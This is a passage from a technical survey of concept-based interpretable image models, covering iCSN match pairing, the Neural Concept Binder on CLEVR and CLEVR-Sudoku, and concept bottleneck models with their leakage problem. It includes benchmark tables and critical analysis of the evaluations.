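Features that always accompany a concept are harder to remove. If every blue object had a white mark, both objects in a blue pair would have it, and swapping their colour codes would leave both pictures correct. The colour slot could therefore represent the mark as well as the colour. Stammer and colleagues suggest that an iCSN could learn to ignore confounders if no pair is labelled as sharing them, but they did not test this on confounded data.

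### What the pairs require

Match pairing is weaker supervision than labelling because it records that two images share an attribute, such as colour, without recording which colour it is. Shu and colleagues note that it can be easier to collect pictures of different people wearing the same glasses than to define and label styles of glasses.

The pairs nevertheless determine the boundaries between colours. If the training data pair turquoise and navy objects as having the same colour, giving each shade its own slot does not help, because after the swap the decoder would receive the navy code when it has to draw turquoise, and vice versa. It does better by drawing an intermediate shade for both.

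Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, object that knowing exactly what two images share may require human labelling or tightly controlled conditions. In their example, a video of a robot arm, the arm and the objects may have moved and the lighting may have changed between two frames, but there is no record of which of these happened. They therefore use pairs without recording what the images share, and assume only that some properties have changed and others have not.

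### Elementary Concept Reasoning and its baselines

Stammer and colleagues generated their own images, which avoided the work of labelling. Their data set, Elementary Concept Reasoning, consists of 64 × 64 pixel images, each with one flat shape in the centre of a plain background. The shape is a circle, triangle, square or pentagon, in red, green, blue or yellow, and either large or small, which makes 32 combinations. The shade of each colour varies randomly. The data set has 5,000 training pairs, in which the two images share one or two of the three attributes, and 2,000 validation images.

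They compared the iCSN with four variational autoencoders (VAEs). In the standard version, the encoder gives a mean and a spread for each coordinate instead of a single value, and training penalises distributions that stray too far from a fixed one. The models differ in the form of their codes and in the supervision they use:

- The β-VAE multiplies this penalty by a constant β, which was 4 here. It learns from single images without any pairs.
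- The Ada-VAE, which comes from Locatello and colleagues, learns from pairs but has to infer what they share. It measures how much the two images' distributions differ on each coordinate and sets a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest difference. It then averages the coordinates below the threshold. If the differences are 0.1, 0.3 and 2.5, the threshold is 1.3, and it averages the first two.
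- The model labelled simply VAE receives the same notes as the iCSN, and averages the coordinates for the attributes that each pair shares.
- The Cat-VAE also receives the notes, but its code consists of probabilities for six categories per attribute. It uses the Gumbel-softmax method, as ProtoPool does.

For each model, a decision tree and a logistic regression predicted the object's combination of colour, shape and size from the code. A prediction counted as correct only if all three attributes were right, so random guessing would score about 3%. The table gives the average accuracy over five training runs, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

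| Model | Supervision | Decision tree (%) | Logistic regression (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | None | 88.98 ± 11.53 | 73.86 ± 18.07 |
| Ada-VAE | Pairs | 63.39 ± 11.32 | 74.07 ± 6.40 |
| VAE | Pairs and shared attributes | 97.28 ± 5.32 | 97.88 ± 0.73 |
| Cat-VAE | Pairs and shared attributes | 74.79 ± 19.45 | 91.17 ± 13.13 |
| iCSN before revision | Pairs and shared attributes | 99.92 ± 0.05 | 99.87 ± 0.07 |
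| iCSN after revision | The same, plus simulated feedback | 100.0 ± 0.00 | 100.0 ± 0.00 |

The VAE with the same notes is the closest comparison, and it trails the unrevised iCSN by only two to three percentage points. Most of the iCSN's advantage over the β-VAE and the Ada-VAE could therefore come from knowing what each pair shares. The β-VAE's results vary widely between runs, which fits an earlier proof, recounted by Locatello and colleagues, that no method can be sure to give each attribute its own coordinates without supervision or built-in assumptions. The Ada-VAE may have done poorly because it relies on few properties changing at once, and two of the three attributes differ in some of these pairs.

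The comparison also favours the iCSN in some ways. According to the supplement by Stammer and colleagues, the iCSN trained for 8,000 passes and the baselines for 2,000. The β-VAE, Ada-VAE and VAE had one continuous coordinate per attribute, while the iCSN had six activations. Three continuous numbers can in principle identify all 32 combinations, but a simple classifier can more easily use a code with a separate position for each concept.

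Stammer and colleagues ran two further tests to see which parts of the design mattered. When the iCSN averaged the encodings of shared attributes instead of swapping codes, its accuracy fell to about 69% with both classifiers. The standard deviation over the five runs was 39.4 points, so some runs probably worked well while others failed almost completely. This suggests that swapping makes training much more reliable. Replacing averaging with swapping in the Cat-VAE lowered its accuracy from 74.79% to 60.85% with the decision tree and from 91.17% to 65.71% with logistic regression.

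Stammer and colleagues conclude that comparison with prototypes works better than a categorical distribution, but their test does not isolate the effect of the prototypes. The Cat-VAE's temperature stayed at 0.1 throughout, while the iCSN's fell gradually. The Cat-VAE's Gumbel-softmax also adds random noise, which the iCSN lacks.

### High accuracy with a visible mistake

In two of the five runs, the iCSN used the same slot for pentagons and circles, probably because its loss compares pixels, and confusing a circle with a pentagon gets fewer pixels wrong than confusing it with a square or triangle. A regular pentagon inscribed in a circle covers about 76% of it, while a square covers 64% and an equilateral triangle 41%.

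This mistake hardly affected the probes. If the four shapes are equally common, a probe that could not tell pentagons from circles would have to guess on half the images, which would limit its accuracy to about 75%. Yet average probe accuracy over all five runs was 99.9%, with a standard deviation below 0.1 points. The difference between the two shapes must therefore have remained somewhere else in the 18 activations, for instance in slots that were supposed to be unused. A classifier could find it there, but a person who looked only at the shared slot would conclude that the network did not distinguish pentagons from circles.

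Stammer and colleagues also measured how stable each concept's code is. They calculated how much the code for an attribute varies among images with the same concept, such as all blue objects, and averaged this variance over all the concepts. The iCSN's variance was much lower than the baselines'. They point out that low variance is not sufficient, since a network that gave every image the same code would have zero variance.

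The comparison is also weak because variance depends on scale. The iCSN's activations lie between 0 and 1, while the coordinates of the β-VAE, Ada-VAE and VAE are unbounded. Dividing every coordinate by ten would reduce the variance a hundredfold without making the code any easier to understand. The Cat-VAE's probabilities also lie between 0 and 1, so its variance is more comparable to the iCSN's.

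A measure from Shu and colleagues avoids this problem:

normalised consistency = 1 − (difference between images with the same concept) / (difference between any two images)

Both differences are average squared distances between the parts of two objects' codes that represent one attribute. If two blue objects differ by 0.02 on average and two random objects differ by 2, the score is 1 − 0.02/2 = 0.99. Dividing the codes by ten divides both distances by 100, to 0.0002 and 0.02, so the score stays at 0.99.

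### Removing and separating concepts

Stammer and colleagues used the trained iCSNs to test four revisions. To find surplus slots, they examined the codes of 32 images, one for each combination of concepts, and noted which slots each concept usually activated and which it rarely or never activated. The codebooks have 18 slots for only ten concepts, so at least eight are unnecessary for these data.

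They then trained the network further with its original loss plus a penalty on the surplus slots. The penalty is each surplus slot's squared activation, averaged across images. It acts like a rule that the network should never detect the concepts in those slots.

For the two runs that confused pentagons with circles, the researchers chose an empty shape slot and added a penalty of (activation − 1)² for that slot on every pentagon in the training set. The penalty reaches zero only when the pentagon fully activates the slot. Afterwards, both probes reached 100% accuracy and the code variance fell almost to zero. The rise in accuracy from 99.9% is weak evidence of the benefit, because the probes could already distinguish the concepts. The lower variance is better evidence, because it means that each concept now had a stable code that a person could recognise.

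Both revisions required fine-tuning, and Stammer and colleagues had to raise τ from 0.00001 to 0.0001 to make it possible. Training can change an activation only if a small change in the scores affects it. Suppose one slot's score is 0.001 below the winning slot's. At τ = 0.0001, a tiny increase in the lower score raises that slot's activation by about 0.45 times as much. At τ = 0.00001, the effect is practically zero, so the penalty would have almost no influence on the network.

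Penalizing surplus slots requires no labels once someone has identified the slots, but separating pentagons from circles requires many. If the shapes are equally common, about 2,500 of the 10,000 training images contain a pentagon, and the simulated user marked all of them. This is equivalent to labelling one concept throughout the training set, which training on pairs was meant to avoid. Stammer and colleagues did not test how few examples would have been enough.

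### Adding a half-circle and spots

The surplus slots are useful when a new concept appears. Stammer and colleagues gave trained iCSNs a set of images that included half-circles, a shape absent from the original data. They propose that a large reconstruction error could alert a person to such an object, because the decoder can only draw shapes it has learned. The simulated user then assigned half-circles to an empty slot in the shape codebook, using the same kind of penalty as for the pentagons.

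Fine-tuning on half-circles alone could damage the older concepts, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. To limit this, the procedure also feeds the network images from its earlier training and penalises changes to the codes it previously gave them. Accuracy rose from 78.87% to 98.30% with the decision tree and from 78.73% to 98.28% with logistic regression.

The starting accuracy is close to what we would expect if the network had given half-circles the same code as another shape. With five equally common shapes, the two that share a code make up 40% of the images. Guessing between them would get half of those wrong, leaving 80% of all images correct. If the test set contained all five shapes in similar numbers, the final accuracy also suggests that the network kept nearly all its older concepts.

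A new attribute needs a new codebook. Stammer and colleagues demonstrated this by adding white spots to the centres of about half the objects. An iCSN normally discards anything that its codebooks do not represent, so the researchers gave the network an additional read-out encoder from the beginning. Its output goes straight to the decoder as continuous numbers, so the network can keep information about the spots before anyone has decided that they matter.

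When the simulated user later asks to add spots as an attribute, a read-out encoder with its own codebook replaces the continuous one. The network trains by swapping codes as before, using new pairs labelled by whether the two objects match in this attribute. Only the new part needs training, and Stammer and colleagues propose freezing all the parts that have already learned colour, shape and size so that the codes for these attributes cannot change.

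Before the revision, the decision tree reached 93.10% accuracy and logistic regression 67.54%. A code with no information about spots would give about 50%, since half the objects have them. The network had therefore already encoded spots, but in a form that a decision tree could use more easily than logistic regression. After the revision, accuracy was 99.85% with the tree and 98.29% with logistic regression.

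This method requires including a continuous read-out in the original network. Without one, the encoder is unlikely to keep information about spots, and a new codebook may have no such information to learn from. The read-out can also let information bypass the prototypes. Because the network never swaps the read-out's values between images, they could carry colour or shape to the decoder. A person who inspected only the prototype slots would then miss part of what determines the reconstruction.

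In all four tests, the feedback came from a program or from rules that the researchers chose, and ground-truth labels identified the relevant images. The results show that correct feedback can change the network as intended, but not whether someone unfamiliar with the system would notice that a slot combined pentagons and circles, or would choose the right correction. Stammer and colleagues say they assumed valid feedback, so the effect of mistaken feedback is also unknown.

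### Pairs of photographs

The evidence for the iCSN comes from Elementary Concept Reasoning, the only data set that *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) mentions when describing the network. Every picture contains a single object in the same position, and each of its attributes has one of a few clearly distinct values. Stammer and colleagues say that more complex scenes may need another system to extract the objects first. They also warn that reconstruction loss may miss fine distinctions. For example, a small beak occupies few pixels and contributes little to the loss, even if it identifies the species.

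Later systems have swapped attributes between photographs without using prototypes. *Learning Common and Salient Generative Factors Between Two Image Datasets* (2025) presents a model that separates the features that two image collections share from those that distinguish one of them. In an experiment with photographs of faces, the model transferred the glasses from one person's picture to pictures of three others. The evaluation used a classifier that recognised glasses in real test photographs with more than 98% accuracy.

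A swap of this kind has no correct answer, because no photograph exists of the same person with the other person's glasses. The iCSN avoids this by swapping only attributes that both images share, so the original images remain the correct answers. *SAGE* (2026) instead trains a second network to distinguish the generated images from real ones. It also encodes each generated image again and penalises differences from the parts that went into it. This removes the need for a shared attribute, but the check depends partly on the same encoders it is meant to train.

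*Omni-Attribute* (Chen, Siarohin and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs in a way that is closer to match pairing. Its encoder receives an image and a written description of an attribute, such as a person's identity or the lighting. Multimodal language models annotated each training pair with lists of the attributes that the two images share and those that differ. The system learns to reconstruct one image from the shared attributes of the other and a text prompt. Another loss brings the encodings of a shared attribute together and pushes those of different attributes apart.

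People and a language model rated the resulting images on 15 attributes, and the system did better than existing image encoders and editing models, especially for abstract attributes. During training, when the annotations for a pair left out a shared attribute, the encoder began to copy the whole image, because reconstructing the other image still required the missing information. Listing everything that two images share is much harder for varied photographs than for coloured shapes, so Chen, Siarohin and colleagues used a 72-billion-parameter model to write the first annotations. Their encodings are also continuous, so they provide no list of concepts for a person to examine or edit.

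## Concepts found by clustering unlabelled images

The Neural Concept Binder learns without pairs, labels or descriptions, whereas Omni-Attribute needs a model to list what each pair of images shares. Unlike the iCSN, it can handle scenes with several objects. Its first stage turns each object into a set of continuous encodings, ideally one for each attribute. The second stage groups similar encodings into clusters and gives each cluster a symbol. Because the symbols are learned without labels, a person has to work out afterwards what each one stands for and correct the ones that are wrong.

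### Separating objects

The first stage uses slot attention, which Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues introduced in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (2020). An encoder turns the scene into a grid of patch encodings, as in ProtoPNet. The network also creates a few object slots, lists of numbers with random starting values. Each slot should end up describing one object. In each round, the network scores every slot against every patch with a dot product. A softmax across the slots then divides each patch among them, so a larger share for one slot leaves less for the others.

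Suppose a scene contains a blue sphere and a red cube, each covering one patch. Slot 1 scores 2 for the sphere's patch and 0 for the cube's, while slot 2 scores the reverse. Slot 1 then gets 88% of the sphere's patch and 12% of the cube's. The network averages the patches using these shares as weights, and a small recurrent network combines the result with the slot's previous numbers. Slot 1 now resembles the sphere more. If the difference in scores grows from 2 to 4, its share of the sphere's patch rises to 98% in the next round.

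The designer has to choose the number of slots in advance, a restriction that *MetaSlot* (2025) tries to remove.

### Separating attributes

A finished slot describes one object, but its numbers can still mix that object's attributes. Singh, Kim and Ahn (2022), in *Neural Systematic Binder*, divide each slot into blocks of equal length. Their system, SysBinder, used 8 or 16 blocks and gave each one its own recurrent network and its own codebook of prototypes. After every update, it compares the block with the K prototypes in its codebook and replaces it with a weighted average of them:

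new block = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_K p_K

The weights come from a softmax over the dot products. A block can be 60% one prototype and 40% another, so it stays continuous. A decoder then reconstructs the image from the blocks of all the slots.

The loss measures only reconstruction quality, so any separation of attributes has to come from the design. The codebooks seem important. When Singh and colleagues removed them, the network separated objects just as well and its slots contained about as much information, but the blocks specialised much less. Replacing the decoder with a simpler one that draws each object separately also reduced specialisation.

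To measure specialisation, Singh and colleagues trained classifiers to predict each attribute and calculated how much each block contributed to the predictions. A block's disentanglement is 1 minus the entropy of its contributions, so it is lower when the block contributes more evenly across the attributes. With four attributes, a block that contributes only to colour scores 1, and a block that contributes equally to colour and size scores 0.5. An attribute's completeness is 1 minus the entropy of the blocks' contributions to it. If colour depends equally on four of 16 blocks, its completeness is 0.5.

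On two collections of rendered scenes, SysBinder nearly doubled both scores compared with earlier methods, but Singh and colleagues describe its absolute performance as far from perfect. They could also swap the colour or shape of two objects by swapping the matching blocks. The network needs spare blocks. It did poorly with four blocks for three attributes and much better with eight. But spare blocks also make it easy for one attribute to spread over several blocks.

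### From blocks to symbols

The Neural Concept Binder clusters the output of SysBinder's encoder without changing the encoder. Its developers encoded images that each contained one object. For each image, they kept the slot with the strongest attention to any part of the image. This choice matched the one based on true object outlines in 99.45% of 2,000 cases. They then clustered the encodings of each block separately with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups of points separated by sparser regions.

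HDBSCAN does not require the number of clusters as an input, so nobody has to decide beforehand how many colours there are. It does require a minimum cluster size and a setting for how many neighbours make a region dense. The developers tried 81 combinations of these two settings and chose among them with a score that uses no labels.

For each cluster, the system stores the average encoding as a prototype, along with several exemplars. Each entry carries its cluster's symbol, and together the entries form the retrieval corpus. *Neural Concept Binder* writes each symbol as a letter for the block and a number for the cluster, such as A3. To describe a new object, the system finds the nearest stored entry for each block and copies its symbol, so 16 blocks produce a list of 16 symbols.

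The corpus usually contains more symbols than a person would want. On CLEVR, where even colour has only eight values, most blocks had up to 50 clusters, and a few had many more. Some of these few contained no useful information, and others encoded the object's position, which varies continuously and has no natural clusters.

### Four ways to inspect a concept

The simplest way to inspect a symbol is to look at examples, either from the corpus or from other images that receive the same symbol. In a model trained on CLEVR-Easy, a version of CLEVR in which all objects are large and metallic, such examples showed that one block had a cluster for each of the three shapes and a fourth that matched none of them. Another block had colour clusters, including two for purple and one with no clear meaning.

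Examples can be misleading if they share more than one property. A person can compare them with examples of another concept, for example to find out why an object received H5 and not H1. They can also change one of the object's blocks and look at the resulting what-if image. If all the examples of a concept are blue cubes, inserting its encoding into a red sphere shows whether the sphere turns blue, becomes a cube or does both. In the developers' tests, an object's shape changed when the inserted entry came from another shape cluster, but not when it came from the same cluster.

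The fourth form of inspection uses the distances between encodings. If a colour block places red objects next to grey ones, the encoder has failed to separate them, and better clustering may not help.

### Merging and deleting entries

Most revisions change only the corpus, so they need no training. Suppose a colour block's encodings consist of a single number and its corpus has five entries:

| Entry | Encoding | Symbol | Stored object |
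|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | A1 | Light purple |
| 2 | 2.0 | A2 | Dark purple |
| 3 | 3.0 | A2 | Blue, in the wrong cluster |
| 4 | 4.0 | A3 | Blue |
| 5 | 5.0 | A3 | Blue |

Two purple objects at 1.2 and 1.9 receive different symbols, A1 and A2. To merge the concepts, a person replaces A2 with A1 in entries 2 and 3. Both objects then receive A1. But a blue object at 3.2 also receives A1, because its nearest entry is entry 3.

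Deleting entry 3 fixes this by moving the border between purple and blue from 3.5, halfway between entries 3 and 4, to 3.0, halfway between entries 2 and 4. The object at 3.2 now receives A3.

Deleting a whole concept can cause objects to receive the wrong symbol. The system always copies the nearest symbol, however far away it is, so if the person also removed entries 4 and 5, a blue object at 5.0 would receive A1, the symbol for purple. In their experiments, the developers avoided one version of this problem when only one concept in a block was worth keeping. They gave all the others a single shared symbol instead of deleting them, so that the useful concept remained distinguishable.

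A person can also add entries. To make turquoise a separate colour, they would store encodings of a few turquoise objects under a new symbol, and objects closer to these than to any blue or green entry would be classified as turquoise. In a similar test on position, a simulated user either merged the clusters in one trained model's position block into "left" and "right" or replaced them all with chosen examples of each. After either change, a classifier could tell which half of the image an object was in.

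Adding entries works only if the encoder already separates turquoise objects from blue ones. Otherwise, the remaining option is to fine-tune the encoder, which the developers suggest but did not test. Fine-tuning would shift the encodings of new objects away from the stored ones, so the corpus would probably need rebuilding.

### Accuracy with many labels and with few

To test how much information the symbols retain, the developers trained decision trees to predict each CLEVR attribute from them. The table gives the average percentage accuracy over colour, shape, size and material. Guessing would score 36.5%. The k-means column shows the results of replacing HDBSCAN with a simpler algorithm that assigns each encoding to the nearest of a fixed number of cluster averages.

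| Labelled examples | SysBinder's continuous blocks | SysBinder's blocks reduced to codebook symbols | Neural Concept Binder | Neural Concept Binder with k-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 98.86 | 86.22 | 97.26 | 97.26 |
| 200 | 97.61 | 81.13 | 96.80 | 96.01 |
| 50 | 93.25 | 61.67 | 94.67 | 87.65 |
| 20 | 79.11 | 49.79 | 88.57 | 73.52 |

With 2,000 examples, the continuous blocks do slightly better than the symbols, because clustering discards detail and sometimes gives an object the wrong symbol. With 20 examples, the symbols do better. One reason is that the continuous encoding contains 2,048 numbers. A decision tree can split 20 examples at 19 places along each of them, which gives it 38,912 possible first splits, and some will fit the examples well by chance. With 16 symbols, it has at most 304 possible first splits if it treats each symbol as a number.

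However, SysBinder's codebook symbols are equally few and do much worse, so having fewer numbers cannot be the whole explanation. SysBinder learned to represent objects with mixtures of prototypes, so reducing each mixture to one prototype loses information. HDBSCAN instead groups the finished encodings. If its clusters match real attributes, a single labelled green object can identify a whole cluster as green. The k-means results support this explanation. K-means clusters do as well as HDBSCAN's with 2,000 examples but worse than the continuous blocks with 20, presumably because they match the attributes less well.

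Each figure averages only three training runs, and with 20 examples the standard deviation was 4.7 points for the symbols and 8.8 for the continuous blocks. The reversal is clearer on CLEVR-Easy, where the symbols reached 94.22% and the continuous blocks 64.88%. Some errors are unavoidable with so few labels, because a random sample of 20 objects lacks at least one of the eight colours almost half the time.

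Storing exemplars as well as averages helped most when labels were scarce. With 20 examples, it raised accuracy from 90.50% to 94.22% on CLEVR-Easy and from 87.55% to 88.57% on CLEVR.

### Sudoku with objects instead of digits

The developers also built CLEVR-Sudoku, in which images of objects replace the digits of a Sudoku. For example, every image that stands for 1 might show a yellow sphere. Each puzzle comes with up to ten example images per digit. A decision tree learns from these examples which symbols go with which digit, then classifies the 51 filled cells. An ordinary Sudoku program fills in the other 30. If the tree misclassifies even one cell, the puzzle can become unsolvable.

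With ten examples per digit, the unsupervised Neural Concept Binder solved about 50% of the puzzles, and a slot attention network trained on labelled object properties solved about 61%. These are averages over two sets of puzzles with opposite results. On CLEVR-Easy puzzles, where digits differ only in colour and shape, the Neural Concept Binder solved 63% and the supervised network 44%. On CLEVR puzzles, where size and material also matter, the Neural Concept Binder solved 38% and the supervised network 78%.

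Small differences in cell accuracy produce large differences in these percentages. On the CLEVR-Easy puzzles, the unsupervised system misread 1.35% of the cells. If the errors were independent, it would get all 51 cells right in only half the puzzles. It solved more than that because the errors tend to occur together. SysBinder's own symbols solved no puzzles. On CLEVR-Easy, they gave errors in about 87% of the cells, compared with 89% for random guessing.

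The developers then revised the corpus in two ways. In the first, they simulated human feedback with a decision tree trained on the true object properties and deleted the concepts that the tree identified as unimportant. In the second, they used GPT-4, a commercial model that can describe images, to list the properties of the stored examples. They deleted a concept if its examples had no property in common and merged two concepts if all their examples shared a property. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved.

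| Puzzles | Examples per digit | Supervised network | Before revision | After GPT-4's revision | After simulated human revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Easy | 1 | 35.2 | 6.1 | 34.6 | 54.4 |
| CLEVR-Easy | 3 | 40.1 | 47.3 | 48.3 | 64.0 |
| CLEVR-Easy | 5 | 42.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 | 67.1 |
| CLEVR-Easy | 10 | 44.4 | 63.2 | 61.8 | 70.1 |
| CLEVR | 1 | 54.9 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| CLEVR | 3 | 70.0 | 12.4 | 16.2 | 36.2 |
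| CLEVR | 5 | 73.9 | 26.6 | 21.8 | 44.8 |
| CLEVR | 10 | 77.7 | 38.2 | 27.8 | 49.0 |

Both kinds of revision helped with one or three examples. Surplus symbols do the most harm when there are few examples, because two yellow spheres can receive different symbols and the tree has too little data to learn that the difference is irrelevant. With more examples, the tree can learn to ignore such differences, and losing a useful concept in the revision does more harm. GPT-4's revisions then lowered the results, by 10 points on CLEVR puzzles with ten examples.

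*Neural Concept Binder* attributes this to inconsistent descriptions from GPT-4, which led to too many deletions and merges. The merging rule may also be at fault because, as described, it does not require the shared property to be the one the block encodes. Two colour clusters whose examples were all cubes would therefore merge, and the block would no longer distinguish the two colours.

Unlike real users, the simulated human knew every object's true properties. Its results show that the corpus contains removable clutter, but not that a person looking at examples would remove the right parts.

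### Removing the concept of grey

The developers also used the symbols to classify a simplified version of the CLEVR-Hans scenes, with one object per image. They first trained a neural classifier on data without confounders and identified the symbols that most affected its decisions for each class. A person then inspected the examples for each symbol in one trained model:

| True rule | Important symbols | Meanings found by inspection |
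|---|---|---|
| Large grey cube | C4, H5, K5, O13, P6 | Grey; red or grey; large; grey; grey |
| Small metal cube | B4, D4, H1, I1, K1 | Cube; small; small; small; small |
| Large blue sphere | B1, C7, H4, O1, P2 | Sphere; blue; blue; small or blue; blue, green or purple |

The person could summarise the classifier's rule for the first class as "a large grey object". The rule leaves out the cube because no other class in these data contains large grey objects. The classifier had likewise learned "a small cube" and "a blue sphere" for the other two classes. Someone who knew the true rules could see from the symbols that the classifier had taken shortcuts, even though it was right more than 95% of the time.

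On the confounded version, with its grey training cubes, the classifier scored 99.22% on the validation images and 79.29% on the test images. The developers tried two corrections. One added a penalty during training whenever the classifier's explanation relied on the symbols for grey. The other set those symbols to zero for every object and retrained the classifier. Both improved test accuracy, but zeroing the symbols worked better and avoids balancing a penalty against accuracy. The developers tested these corrections on only one model.

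The symbols can separate the colour grey from the cube, which the object outlines in the earlier CLEVR-Hans experiment could not, but someone has to find every symbol that encodes grey. For the first class alone, the classifier relied on four of them in four different blocks. Even after these symbols are zeroed, a retrained classifier could learn to identify grey objects by their lack of a colour symbol, if every other colour still has one. The improved test accuracy suggests that it did not rely heavily on this.

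### Clusters that mix two concepts

Symbol H5 represents objects that are either red or grey. This does little harm when the aim is only to recognise objects, since C4 represents grey alone and can distinguish the two. It becomes a problem when someone wants to remove one concept and keep the other. If they want to remove grey but keep red, setting H5 to zero also removes information about red objects, while keeping it leaves some information about grey.

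A person can split H5 into red and grey only if the encoder places the two colours' entries apart. Suppose the red entries are at 1.0 and 1.2, the grey ones at 2.0 and 2.2, and the cluster's average at 1.6. The person can delete the average, which represents neither colour, and give the grey entries a new symbol. A new object then counts as red below 1.6 and grey above it. But if the red entries are at 1.0 and 1.4 and the grey ones at 1.2 and 1.6, an object's nearest entry is not a reliable sign of its colour. Editing the corpus can't separate the two colours in that case, so the encoder has to change.

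Some mixing probably begins in the encoder. Besides H5, block H has symbols for small objects (H1) and blue objects (H4), so it encodes both size and colour. Block O has one symbol for grey and another for objects that are small or blue. In Singh and colleagues' terms, these are failures of disentanglement, and the spread of grey over four blocks is a failure of completeness. Both carry over into the clustering.

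The developers acknowledge that their system depends on good initial blocks. When they stopped training the encoder after 50 passes through the data instead of 600, accuracy on CLEVR with 20 labelled examples fell from 88.57% to 83.46%. The Sudoku results suggest a stronger dependence on the individual training run. The published averages and standard deviations imply that, after simulated human revision of the corpus, the three models solved about 92%, 53% and 2% of the CLEVR puzzles with ten examples per digit, so revision evidently could not fix the third model.

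The developers propose using the distances between encodings to find such models and exclude them. On CLEVR they excluded the model that solved 2%, which raised the average from 49% to 73%. On CLEVR-Easy, the same arithmetic gives model scores of 97%, 69% and 44%, and they excluded the model at 69%. This check can therefore reveal a complete failure, but it missed the weakest model on CLEVR-Easy.

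### Later work on blocks and photographs

*LinSlot* (Gandhi, Giri and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to SysBinder dividing every slot into equal blocks while it is still learning to find objects. LinSlot learns to find objects first, then breaks each finished slot down into many directions. The blocks compete for these directions the way slots compete for patches.

The approach assumes that an object's encoding is roughly a sum of contributions from its attributes, so changing red to blue should move the encoding in the same direction for any object. Gandhi and colleagues compared these directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. For slot attention on CLEVR-Easy, the similarity was 0.66 between two measurements of the same change and 0.22 between measurements of different changes. For another slot method on MOVi-C, which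 places rendered objects on natural backgrounds, the corresponding figures were 0.22 and 0.10.

They also prove that, under this assumption and some others, a model can recover the correct blocks from given slots, apart from their order and starting point. One condition is that no attribute's number of values equals the product of two other attributes' numbers. With two sizes, two materials and four shapes, for example, a model could mistake the four combinations of size and material for a single attribute with four values. The proof also assumes that attributes vary independently. *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* (2026) points out that concepts meaningful to people are often dependent, as with "apple" and "red", so it adds weak supervision.

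LinSlot separated attributes better than SysBinder on CLEVR-Easy and on a harder version with 137 colours, where even the best SysBinder model had trouble swapping the sizes of two objects. The two performed about equally on scenes with realistic textures. LinSlot's results also varied less between training runs, which addresses the weakness seen in the Sudoku results. But all three datasets are synthetic, and LinSlot's blocks are continuous mixtures of prototypes, so a person would still need to cluster them to obtain symbols.

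Even the first step, separating objects, is harder in photographs. Tian, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *ContextFusion and Bootstrap* that slot attention methods lack high-level information about what objects are and so depend too much on low-level features. They also note that these methods cannot fine-tune the encoder, because learning from reconstruction requires stable patch encodings. Their additions improved object separation on simulated and real images but do not divide objects into attributes.

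Systems that find attributes or concepts in photographs usually rely on more than the photographs themselves, such as written descriptions or pretrained models. *DiCo* (2026) finds photographs of a person from a written description. It divides slots into colour, texture and shape, as SysBinder does, but uses the descriptions to guide the division. *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (2025) replaces slot attention with a pretrained object detector, which cuts out up to a set number of objects. A second pretrained model scores the whole photograph and each cut-out for a list of concepts, and a weighted sum of the combined scores gives the answer.

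How the system combines the scores affects which rules it can express. If it keeps only the highest score for "cat", it can't distinguish two cats from one. Counting the objects that activate the concept preserves the difference, which matters for a class such as "pair of pets" in the photograph collection built to test the system. The system outperformed concept bottleneck models that score only the whole image. But its concepts come from a fixed pretrained model, so it has no corpus of clusters in which a user could merge two clusters for purple or delete a misplaced example.

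## Named concepts tied to prototype images

After clustering, a person still has to work out what each symbol stands for. Developers can avoid this by choosing the concepts in advance and labelling the training images with them. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) takes this approach with networks that first predict named concepts, such as "black wings", from an image and then predict the answer from those concepts alone.

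### From concepts to an answer

One model graded arthritis in knee X-rays using ten features that radiologists assess, such as bone spurs. Another identified 200 species of bird using 112 attributes, such as wing colour. A person can correct the model's prediction of these concepts for a single image. For example, if a radiologist sees that an apparent bone spur is only an artefact of the X-ray, she can change the bone spur score, and the model recalculates the grade.

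Koh and colleagues trained the second stage, which turns concepts into an answer, in three ways. In an independent bottleneck, the second stage learns from the true concept labels, and in a sequential bottleneck, it learns from the predictions of an already trained first stage. A joint bottleneck trains both stages together, so errors in the answer also change how the network predicts concepts. An ordinary network misidentified 17.5% of the bird photographs, compared with 19.9% for the joint bottleneck, 24.0% for the independent one and 24.3% for the sequential one. On the X-rays, all three bottlenecks were about as accurate as the ordinary network.

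An output named "has stripes" may respond to something other than stripes. Suppose a network learns this concept from 500 photographs of striped animals, 480 of them on dry grassland, and 500 of plain animals, 20 of them on grassland. An output that responds only to grassland classifies 960 of the 1,000 photographs correctly, and it will score about 96% on validation images from the same source. Interventions do not expose the fault, because setting "has stripes" to 1 makes "zebra" more likely whatever the output normally responds to. The fault appears only in images where stripes and grassland do not occur together, such as a zebra in a stable or a horse on grassland.

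Koh and colleagues acknowledge that a model can reach high concept accuracy through such accidental correlations. Their bird labels make more of these correlations possible. To remove labelling errors, they gave every bird of a species the same attributes by majority vote. If most crows in the data have black wings, a photograph that hides a crow's wings is still labelled as showing black wings, and a network can predict that label by recognising the crow's beak. Concept labels alone do not guarantee that people can understand the concepts a network learns, which Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) describe in *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of these models, as "ideally human-understandable".

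### How a concept score leaks information

Even an output that responds to the right feature can carry extra information, which researchers call leakage. A hard concept is a yes or no, while a soft concept is a score such as 0.07. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) illustrates the difference with a model that must tell odd digits from even ones using only two concepts. Suppose these are "is a 3" and "is a 4". As hard concepts, both are "no" for a 7 and for an 8, so the second stage cannot tell the two digits apart. But an 8 looks a little like a 3, so its soft scores might be 0.07 and 0.01, while those of a 7 might be 0.01 and 0.03. The second stage can learn to use these small differences to classify the 8 as even and the 7 as odd.

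*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures it as the amount by which the soft scores reduce uncertainty about the answer:

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

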